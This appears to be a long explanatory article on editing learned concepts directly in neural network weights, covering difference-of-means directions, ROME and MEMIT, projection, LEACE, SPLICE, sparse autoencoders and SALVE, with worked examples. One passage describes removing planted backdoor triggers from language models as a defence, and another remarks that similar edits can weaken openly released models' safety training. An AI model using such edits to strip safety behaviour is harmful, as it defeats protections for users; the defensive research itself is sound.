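# Editing learned concepts in a trained network's weights: methods, limits and side effects

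## What it means to edit a concept in a trained network's weights

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its task well, changing millions or billions of them at a time, according to the AI company Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023). The trained network responds to things that no programmer put in, such as church towers, the gender of a noun, or whether a question calls for a short answer.

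Concept editing changes a trained network's weights to strengthen a learned concept, weaken it or combine it with another. The editor usually computes the change from a formula in a single step, and it affects every later run of the network. Researchers have made such edits in image classifiers, image generators and language models.

### One layer, with numbers

Most layers in a network are built around a matrix multiplication. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might compute its first output as 3 times the first input plus 1 times the second, and its second output as 1 times the first input minus 1 times the second. An input of (2, 1) would then give an output of (7, 1).

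The numbers 3, 1, 1 and −1 are the layer's weights. They form its weight matrix, W, and are the same for every input. The numbers 2, 1, 7 and 1 are activations, which the network computes for a particular input. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of inputs and outputs, and between multiplications the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Just as two outputs are the coordinates of a point on a plane, a thousand outputs are the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

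Language models and many image models use a design called the transformer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. Both blocks read from the stream and add their output to it (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*). The last step in each block is a matrix multiplication whose result goes directly into the stream, so changing that matrix changes what the block can contribute.

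### Directions that stand for concepts

Many learned concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. The best-known early example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "king" from "queen", so adding this male-to-female vector to "king" gives a result near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from there to the current hypothesis that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. One activation vector can have components along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, which would score highly along directions for tallness, symmetry,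 pyramid and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself.

The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange the numbers they add in a spiral. Researchers have confirmed that many other concepts are directions, but Lee and colleagues point out that success with one concept, layer or model does not guarantee success with another. The result also depends heavily on how the researcher frames the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout of the activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when researchers had it distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones instead. An editor therefore has to check that the concept they want to edit is a direction in the layer they want to change.

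To find a concept direction, an editor usually runs the network on examples with the concept and examples without it, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second group's average from the first's. Suppose that in the small layer above, the average is (5, 6) with the concept and (2, 2) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the concept direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (7, 1) extends 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 units along d.

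According to *IDEEA* (2026), steering methods that involve no training most often use this difference of means as the steering vector, the direction that pushes a model toward or away from a trait. Methods differ in which tokens they take activations from. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) record activations at the last token of the user's message. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the model write answers, sort them by whether they show the trait, and average the activations over each answer's tokens.

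*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested how reliable a concept's direction is by computing it separately from two halves of a dataset and comparing the two results by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.01 for a random direction and 0.29 for a regression-based method. This is good evidence that the direction is stable in a small sample, but weaker evidence that it represents only the concept, since both halves could produce a direction that mixes the concept with whatever else separates the two groups of examples. Hewitt (2026) is more sceptical in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He calls averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces odd, unnatural objects, and notes that steering vectors found by gradient descent work better.

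### Strengthening, weakening and recombining

With a direction in hand, the edit itself is short:

W′ = W + s · d dᵀW

Here dᵀW is a row of numbers giving how far each input pushes the layer's output along d. In the example it is (2.6, −0.2). Multiplying by d turns those numbers back into outputs along the concept direction, and s is the edit strength. Setting s to 0.5 changes the weights from 3, 1, 1 and −1 to 3.78, 0.94, 2.04 and −1.08. The input has not changed, but the output has:

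| Edit | s | Output for input (2, 1) | Distance along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (7, 1) | 5 |
| Concept strengthened by half | 0.5 | (8.5, 3) | 7.5 |
| Concept weakened by half | −0.5 | (5.5, −1) | 2.5 |
| Concept taken to zero | −1 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Concept reversed | −2 | (1, −7) | −5 |

The part of each row orthogonal to d stays the same. A weight edit is a direct change to a network's stored weights after training, and it lasts until someone reverses it.

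Glass and colleagues used the strengthening version to make language models more concise. They contrasted prompts that call for brief answers with prompts that call for long ones, and amplified the resulting direction in five models of 3 to 14 billion weights. On test questions that came with an instruction to be brief, the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Setting the strength to 1 in every layer produced degenerate text in early trials, so they tuned it layer by layer. Because amplification multiplies an activation's existing component along d, it does nothing to an activation that has no such component.

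Recombining is the least settled of the three operations. Its simplest case, in the last row of the table, replaces a concept with its opposite. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more general problem of switching, in which inputs that show one concept should come out showing a different one while everything else stays the same. Reversing the first concept isn't enough, because its opposite is rarely the concept one wants. *MidSteer* gives a formula for the switch that changes the rest of the activation as little as possible, and reports tests on language models and image generators. Another kind of recombination adds together weight changes from separate rounds of training.

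### What sets it apart from fine-tuning, steering and fact editing

Fine-tuning also changes the weights. It continues training on new examples by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would make the desired output more likely and adjusts the weights accordingly. The direction emerges from the examples, whereas in a concept edit the editor chooses it first and then writes it into the weights. Activation steering also uses a chosen direction, but it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so switching off the extra code restores the original model.

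Fact editing is the technique most closely related to concept editing and the easiest to confuse with it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one stored association, such as the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. ROME treats an MLP layer as a lookup table in which an input pattern, the key, retrieves an output pattern, the value. The key is the average of the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with varied openings. The value is an output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME then stores the pair in the layer with a rank-one edit, a weight change of the form strength times u kᵀ, which adds u to the layer's output in proportion to how far the input points along k.

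ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can edit thousands at once, such as "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple". Meng and colleagues used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. Fact edits are meant to be narrow, so an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball fails if it also changes Kobe Bryant's. A concept edit, by contrast, is meant to affect every input in which the concept appears.

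Fact edits and concept edits have the same algebraic form, because the formula for strengthening a concept is also a rank-one edit, with d as u and Wᵀd as k. They differ in what the key matches, which is a named subject for a fact edit and anything that already pushes the layer's output along the concept for a concept edit. Even this distinction is not strict. Flovik (2025) adapted ROME as a comparison for *SALVE*, his method for editing concepts in image classifiers, and used it to suppress a whole class of images. The adapted ROME cut accuracy on that class to near zero with little effect on the others, much as SALVE did.

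### Two borderline cases

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Gradient descent produces the vector, but someone can then add any multiple of it to the original model, including a negative one, without further training. It makes sense to count the addition as a weight edit and the fine-tuning as the way of finding the direction. Excluding every method that involves training would be too strict, because it would rule out ROME, which finds its values by gradient descent, and editors that get their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into separate features. A task vector does require the examples and the training run that a difference of means avoids, and it can also include anything else the model learned during fine-tuning.

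Deleting a single neuron is also hard to classify. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron in a transformer's MLP block adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector is one column of the weight matrix. If the inputs to the two-input layer are the activations of two neurons, deleting the second neuron sets its column, (1, −1), to zero, and the output for (2, 1) becomes (6, 2). This is a rank-one weight edit, but whether it edits a concept depends on what the neuron does.

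Deleting one neuron will often remove only part of a concept, or parts of several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so deleting it would affect both. It also usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Deletion still looks more defensible than it did when the standard view was that neurons are a poor guide to concepts, a view famously illustrated by a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread such cases, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer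 of the cases they sampled.

### Why anyone wants such edits, and why precision is in doubt

Editing weights has practical advantages. An edited matrix is the same size as the old one, so the model runs at the same speed and on the same software. Because the matrix is fixed, a developer can test it once and then ship it, which Flovik sees as an advantage where rules demand "fixed, verifiable model states". Editing also requires no ordinary training data, only enough examples to locate the concept. In a recent case, short synthetic texts were enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instructed to improve the mathematics of a small language model, noticed that the model kept getting stuck in loops. It wrote texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them and edited the MLP output matrices. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed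 that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations.

It is much less clear whether an edit changes only what its maker intended. When Flovik weakened a feature for towers in an image classifier, accuracy on petrol pumps fell, plausibly because some old pumps are shaped like columns. Accuracy on chain saws unexpectedly rose slightly. Such side effects are likely wherever two concepts share directions or weights, which is called entanglement. A single direction may also be too crude to represent a concept. *WAQS* (2026) cites recent work that models concepts as curved surfaces, which a straight line can only approximate.

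An editor cannot assume that doubling the strength of an edit gives twice as much of the same concept. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that pushes a language model toward four different tasks, depending only on how much of it he adds. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, added together, steer toward an unrelated third. He searched for these vectors deliberately and applied them to activations, so his results do not show that an ordinary weight edit behaves this way.

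## Removing a concept direction by projection

The simplest way to take a concept out of a weight matrix is to subtract its direction from everything the matrix produces. Suppose the matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx, and v is a concept direction of length 1. The output extends vᵀy units along v, so v(vᵀy) is the part of the output that lies on v. Subtracting a times this part gives

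y′ = y − a v(vᵀy) = (I − a v vᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The same subtraction applies to every input, so an editor can store it in the weights once:

W′ = (I − a v vᵀ)W

The edit W − a · v vᵀW is the strengthening formula W + s · d dᵀW with v for d and −a for s. Because v has length 1, the edit multiplies the output's component along v by (1 − a) and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. Setting a to 1 removes the component along v, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, 2 reverses it, and a negative value strengthens it.

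An output of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along v = (0.6, 0.8). An edit of strength a = 1 changes the output to (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. With a = 0.5 the output becomes (1.4, 0.2), with a = 2 it becomes (−0.4, −2.2), and with a = −0.5 it becomes (2.6, 1.8). Only a = 1 destroys information. For any other a, a second edit of strength a/(a − 1) restores the original matrix. For example, an edit of strength 1/3 undoes one of strength −0.5.

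Reversal works in both directions, which is often unwanted. When Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, it also turned motorcycles into horses. On prompts for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9, while the score for "horse" rose from 51.8 to 68.3. Their own one-way formula left both scores almost unchanged on those prompts. They changed activations rather than weights, but note that the same operations can be built into the weight matrices.

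### Which matrices have to change

A transformer's residual stream is a sum of many terms, so no single matrix produces it. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, the stream starts as the token's embedding plus an embedding of its position. The attention and MLP blocks then add their outputs to it.

Projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each term and adding the results, so an edit that misses a term leaves that term's component along v in the residual stream. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 1), which has a component of 1.4 along v, and an MLP block adds (2, 1), which has a component of 2. Editing only the MLP's output matrix removes the 2 and leaves the 1.4 for later layers to use. To match a projection of the activations, the editor has to change the embeddings, every attention output matrix, every MLP output matrix and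 any constants that the blocks add.

The match is exact only for a = 1. With a = 0.5, the weight edit halves each contribution once, but code that halves the stream's component after every layer halves the early contributions repeatedly. The direction also has to be the same throughout the network, because each layer passes on the stream it received along with its own addition. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), which removes directions to make models smaller, faces the same constraint. Using different directions in different layers requires an extra matrix on the path between them, which adds storage and computing time.

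Editing early layers changes the input to later layers, so measurements from the original model can become inaccurate. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order and recompute the activations after each edit.

An editor can instead change the matrices that read from the stream. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) lists these as the query, key and value matrices of the attention block and the input matrices of the MLP block. The projection then goes on the other side, W′ = W(I − a v vᵀ), so it acts on the input before the matrix does. The concept stays in the stream, but the edited matrix no longer responds to it. This is useful when the concept should stop affecting one block but remain available to others. Editing every matrix that reads from the stream, including the final one that turns it into token scores, has nearly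 the same effect as editing every matrix that writes to it. The effects differ slightly because most transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it, and the concept's remaining component still affects the scale.

### From chosen word pairs to learned directions

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used projection on word embeddings trained on Google News. This was already a weight edit, because a table of embeddings is a weight matrix with one vector per word. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the direction that accounted for most of the variation among the differences. They then removed this direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled each vector to length 1.

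Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 of these words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. A further step made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for gender, so that "babysit" was equally close to both. As a side effect, this step erases the legal sense of "grandfather", as in "to grandfather a regulation".

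Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6 per cent after it. The edited embedding completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

A direction built from ten chosen pairs reflects the researchers' idea of gender, but the embedding also contained gender information outside that idea. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten hand-picked directions from another set of embeddings and found that a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7 per cent accuracy. When they learned the ten directions from data instead, accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent.

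Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. These steps are repeated until no classifier does better than chance. After 35 rounds, accuracy on the word vectors had dropped from 100 to 49.3 per cent. The edited vectors also agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489.

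However, each round deletes at least one dimension, and the losses add up. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies encoded by the language model BERT. The gap between men and women in how often the system predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. They noted that the projection can be built into the profession classifier's weights, which is the reading-side edit described above.

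*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 of those rounds, and disturbs the remaining space less. In the earlier example, the averages were (5, 6) with the concept and (2, 2) without it. Projecting out v = (0.6, 0.8), the direction of their difference, moves both to (0.32, −0.24), so the groups no longer differ on average in any direction. Removing a classifier's direction can take more rounds because the classifier usually relies on a direction other than v. If it used only the first coordinate, removing that would leave the averages 4 apart on the second, which the next classifier could use.

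### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing useful about a concept if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so when these averages are equal, every group gets the same average score and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, a family of error measures that includes those normally used to train classifiers.

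Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by expected squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and an added constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix A whitens the activations, which means that it gives them equal variance in every direction and removes the correlations between coordinates. Q projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and A⁺ reverses the whitening. For a concept that is simply present or absent, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this reduces to

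r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the two averages. The activation moves along δ, as it does in a plain projection, but the size of the step depends on Σ, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot anyway. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that the two methods coincide when the activations average zero and are already white. Stored in a weight matrix, this version of LEACE is a rank-one edit plus a constant, so a layer without a constant term would need one.

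Adjusting for correlations makes a large difference in practice. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from the activations entering every layer of several language models, refitting at each layer from the first onward. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method with the same guarantee but no adjustment for correlations raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions had no effect. On BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360. On the biographies, LEACE cut the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

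The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose the activations along some direction are −3 and 3 with the concept, and −1 and 1 without it. Both groups average zero, but a classifier that uses the distance from zero can separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had already found that a small nonlinear network could recover gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy from word vectors edited with their own method. Newer methods add a step after LEACE. *MANCE* (2026) removes two more directions, where the groups' variances differ most, and then searches iteratively for what remains. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions alike. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail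 how the data arose.

Groups can have equal averages over a whole population but different averages within parts of it. A linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across all biographies but still able to predict it among nurses, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses the same gap in LEACE, and adds that a linear score can still rank people with an attribute above people without it more often than chance, because LEACE's guarantee covers average loss, not ranking.

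### Keeping a related signal

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but even a small change can alter something the model needs. To address this, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLICE, which removes one concept while keeping the activations' covariance with a second label exactly the same. They proved that this extra condition makes no difference if one freely retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations. It does matter when the rest of the network stays frozen, as it does after a weight edit.

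Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from guessing "he" or "she" from stereotypes about professions, while keeping factual cues such as "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79, where 1 means no influence. The multiplier for factual gender was originally 15.71, and changed to 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 7.68 after LEACE and 13.43 after SPLICE. SPLICE thus strengthened the influence of factual gender in one model and weakened it in the other, which shows that preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. They edited the last layer, and report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

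*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) applies LEACE to the MLP weights of the same models. In Llama 3 8B, this cut the influence of stereotypes on pronoun choice from 0.262 to 0.084, but it also cut the influence of factual gender from 0.333 to 0.157. A variant that leaves some directions intact to protect factual gender preserved more of its influence (0.209), but also more of the influence of stereotypes (0.140). In Llama 2 7B, the variant raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.28 to 23.66. The older weight edit from *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) raised it only to 21.51 and removed slightly less of the stereotypes' influence.

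Kim and colleagues protect directions without using covariances. They remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model, and they do not want to disturb its refusals of harmful requests in the process. They take u, the part of v that is orthogonal to the protected directions, and compute

W′ = W − u(vᵀW) / (uᵀu)

If the first coordinate is the protected one, u is (0, 0.8), and the output (2, 1) becomes (2, −1.5). This removes the component along v and leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but it shifts the output by 2.5 units, compared with 2 for a plain projection. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that such edits must amplify more as the two directions get closer. When the trigger was known, the method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences Kim and colleagues compared, with little change in the models' abilities or safety.

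### Writing style in language models

In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) used the formula with a negative a to add a style instead of removing one. They gave a model 10,000 instructions, each with and without a system prompt asking for the style. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two sets of last-token activations to get a direction. They then used GPT-4 as a judge to choose the layer whose direction worked best, and strengthened that direction in the attention and MLP output matrices of all layers.

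They tested eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. The best strengths lay between 1.1 and 1.4, which means that each edited matrix wrote 2.1 to 2.4 times as much along the style direction as before. GPT-4 also graded the answers, with these average results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Quality out of 10 | Answers in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.89 | 0% |
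| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit, strength 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Weight edit, best strength for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Weight edit, then fine-tuning | 7.95 | 96% |

In Xu and Sheng's results, system prompts produced single styles more reliably than the edit did, although their paper describes the edit as more reliable. The edit did better only on mixed styles, producing a pessimistic and poetic style in 95 per cent of answers and a poetic style with emoji in 92 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for system prompts. Its clearer advantage is that it takes up no room in the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

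The low quality at strength 1.0 is odd, since a weaker edit should do less damage. The grader counted style as part of quality, but that doesn't seem to explain the low score, because the unedited model showed no style at all and scored 7.89. Xu and Sheng say only that the result shows the importance of choosing the right strength.

The edit slightly lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.24 to 68.75 per cent. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell more, from 59.05 to 55.64 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B showed almost the same pattern, and Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes models slightly more likely to state things they have not verified. Similar edits can also weaken the safety training of openly released models.

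The method works for broad styles but not for detailed characters. When Xu and Sheng tried to create the character of a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids, the model's answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt produced. They conclude that such edits can only activate patterns the model already has, which is consistent with amplification only multiplying an existing component.

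## Turning one learned feature up or down

An editor must know which concept to look for before computing its direction from contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions from unlabelled activations and can rebuild any activation by combining only a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and work out afterwards, by hand or with a language model, what each one stands for. An editor can then pick a feature and strengthen or weaken it in the weights.

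### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ usually sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is, plus a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

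‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the feature activations, and λ sets how heavily they count.

Suppose a decoder for a two-dimensional activation space has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, either as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second or as 5 of the third alone. The sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. If a network often produces activations along (0.6, 0.8), a feature with that direction lowers the total loss, so the autoencoder learns it without anyone naming the concept.

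Sparse autoencoders are deliberately given more features than the activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on 2,304-dimensional activations from a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used 500 million tokens of text and had between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

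They also tested whether such autoencoders find the features that are really there. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in these activations while missing most of the known features. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

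Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones restricted in what they could learn. In one test, editing features should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its residents speak French. Normal autoencoders scored 0.72, and autoencoders whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting point scored 0.73. This is weaker evidence against normal autoencoders than it seems, because a direction that close to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along another direction. With completely random directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Those scores are still high enough that a successful edit doesn't prove the feature is one of the network's own concepts.

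### SALVE: scaling the last layer's weights

Flovik's method, SALVE, uses a sparse autoencoder to edit image classifiers. He worked mainly with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and repeated the main experiments on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. He fine-tuned both on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. He then trained an autoencoder on the last activations before the classification layer, which number 512 per image in ResNet-18 and 768 in ViT-B/16. His encoder leaves out σ, so a feature's activation can be positive or negative.

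One way to find the feature that matters most for a class is to average each feature's activation over the images in that class and pick the feature whose average is furthest from zero. The average is small for a feature that is rarely active, and for one whose positive activations on some images largely cancel its negative activations on others.

He then checks what the feature represents in two ways. The first adjusts the pixels of a random noise image to make the feature as active as possible. For the golf ball feature, this produced round objects with a golf ball's texture. The second draws a heat map of the parts of a photograph that most affect the feature. In a picture of a golf ball, the second most active feature corresponded to the ball's surface texture, and the next two to parts of the club.

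The edit changes the weights of the classification layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± a|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from activation j to class i, cⱼ is entry j of the feature's column in the decoder, and a is the edit strength. A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign enhances it. The maximum stops a weight at zero, so strong suppression cannot flip its sign.

SALVE multiplies existing weights, whereas earlier edits added or subtracted a direction. It changes every class's weight on activation j by the same factor, so the edit amounts to turning some activations up or down before they reach the classifier. It affects one class most because that class depends most on those activations.

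Unlike removing the feature's direction by projection, SALVE can reduce an image's evidence for a class even if the image doesn't contain the feature, as long as it uses the same activations. Suppose the decoder column is (0.8, −0.6) and an image's activation is (0.6, 0.8). The two are orthogonal, so projection would leave the image's score unchanged. SALVE at strength 1 multiplies the weights on the two activations by 0.2 and 0.4, so the image loses most of its evidence for whatever class it supported.

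### The critical suppression threshold

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Flovik asks how strong an edit has to be to wipe out the evidence for the correct class. Leaving aside the constant that the layer adds for each class, the logit for one class is z = Σ wⱼxⱼ, where x is the image's activation vector. After suppression it is

z(a) = Σ wⱼ · max(0, 1 − a|cⱼ|) · xⱼ

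As long as a is below 1/|cⱼ| for every j, no weight has reached zero and the maximum has no effect. The sum then splits in two:

z(a) = Σ wⱼxⱼ − a Σ |cⱼ|wⱼxⱼ = z − aR

R is the sensitivity, the rate at which the logit z(a) falls as the edit strength a increases. The logit reaches zero at the critical suppression threshold, a_crit = z/R.

For an image of a church with activations (2, 1, 1), church weights (1.5, 0.5, −0.9) and feature contributions c = (0.8, 0.2, 0), the logit is 3 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 2.6. The sensitivity is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the threshold is 2.6/2.5 = 1.04.

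The prediction changes well before that. Suppose a rival class has a logit of 1.0 that comes entirely from the third activation. Since c₃ is zero, the edit leaves this logit alone:

| Edit strength | Church logit | Rival's logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | Church |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.0 | Church |
| 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 1.04 | 0 | 1.0 | Rival |

The network stops predicting "church" once that class's score falls below its nearest competitor's, which happens when the strength passes 0.64. Accuracy on a class can therefore collapse at strengths below the threshold. If the competing class also depended on the first activation, its score would fall too, and it would overtake the church score only at 0.94.

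The formula z/R is no longer accurate once some weight reaches zero. If the third church weight were −0.3 instead of −0.9, the logit would be 3.2 and the formula would give 1.28. But the first weight reaches zero at a strength of 1.25, after which the logit falls much more slowly, so the true threshold is 2. If the third weight were positive, the logit would never reach zero. Flovik leaves out images whose logit never reaches zero, and also computes the threshold numerically to avoid the approximation.

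The approximation holds for most images in ResNet-18 but fails for most in ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 also has a wider gap between the strength at which half a class's images are misclassified and the strength that removes all the evidence. Flovik suggests that ViT-B/16 is less confident, so competing classes are closer. The example supports this, since the church would lose at 0.24 if its rival were at 2.0 instead of 1.0.

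Flovik treats the threshold as a measure of how much a class relies on its main feature, but the threshold also depends on the length of the decoder column. Doubling every cⱼ doubles R and halves the threshold without changing the classifier. His training objective does not fix this length, so a difference in threshold between two classes may come partly from the autoencoder.

### How well SALVE suppresses a class

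Flovik first tried the edit on a photograph showing both a church and a golf ball. ResNet-18 had classified it as a church, but suppressing the church feature changed the prediction to golf ball, as did enhancing the golf ball feature. On the Imagenette test set, suppressing the church feature cut accuracy on churches to near zero and barely affected the other nine classes. As the strength of the suppression increased, accuracy on churches held steady at first and then dropped sharply. The same edit worked on the other classes and on ViT-B/16.

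The result held across ten autoencoders that Flovik trained from different random starting points. Each learned a different set of features, but the curves of accuracy against strength were almost identical, and the same classes were hardest to suppress every time.

On ResNet-18, activation steering and Flovik's adapted version of ROME both suppressed the class about as well as SALVE. The adapted ROME uses a single image's activations as its key and sets a target logit of −10 for the unwanted class. For the church image above, this means subtracting 2.1 × (2, 1, 1) from the church weights, which become (−2.7, −1.6, −3.0). ResNet-18's last activations are never negative, so the subtraction lowers the church logit for every image.

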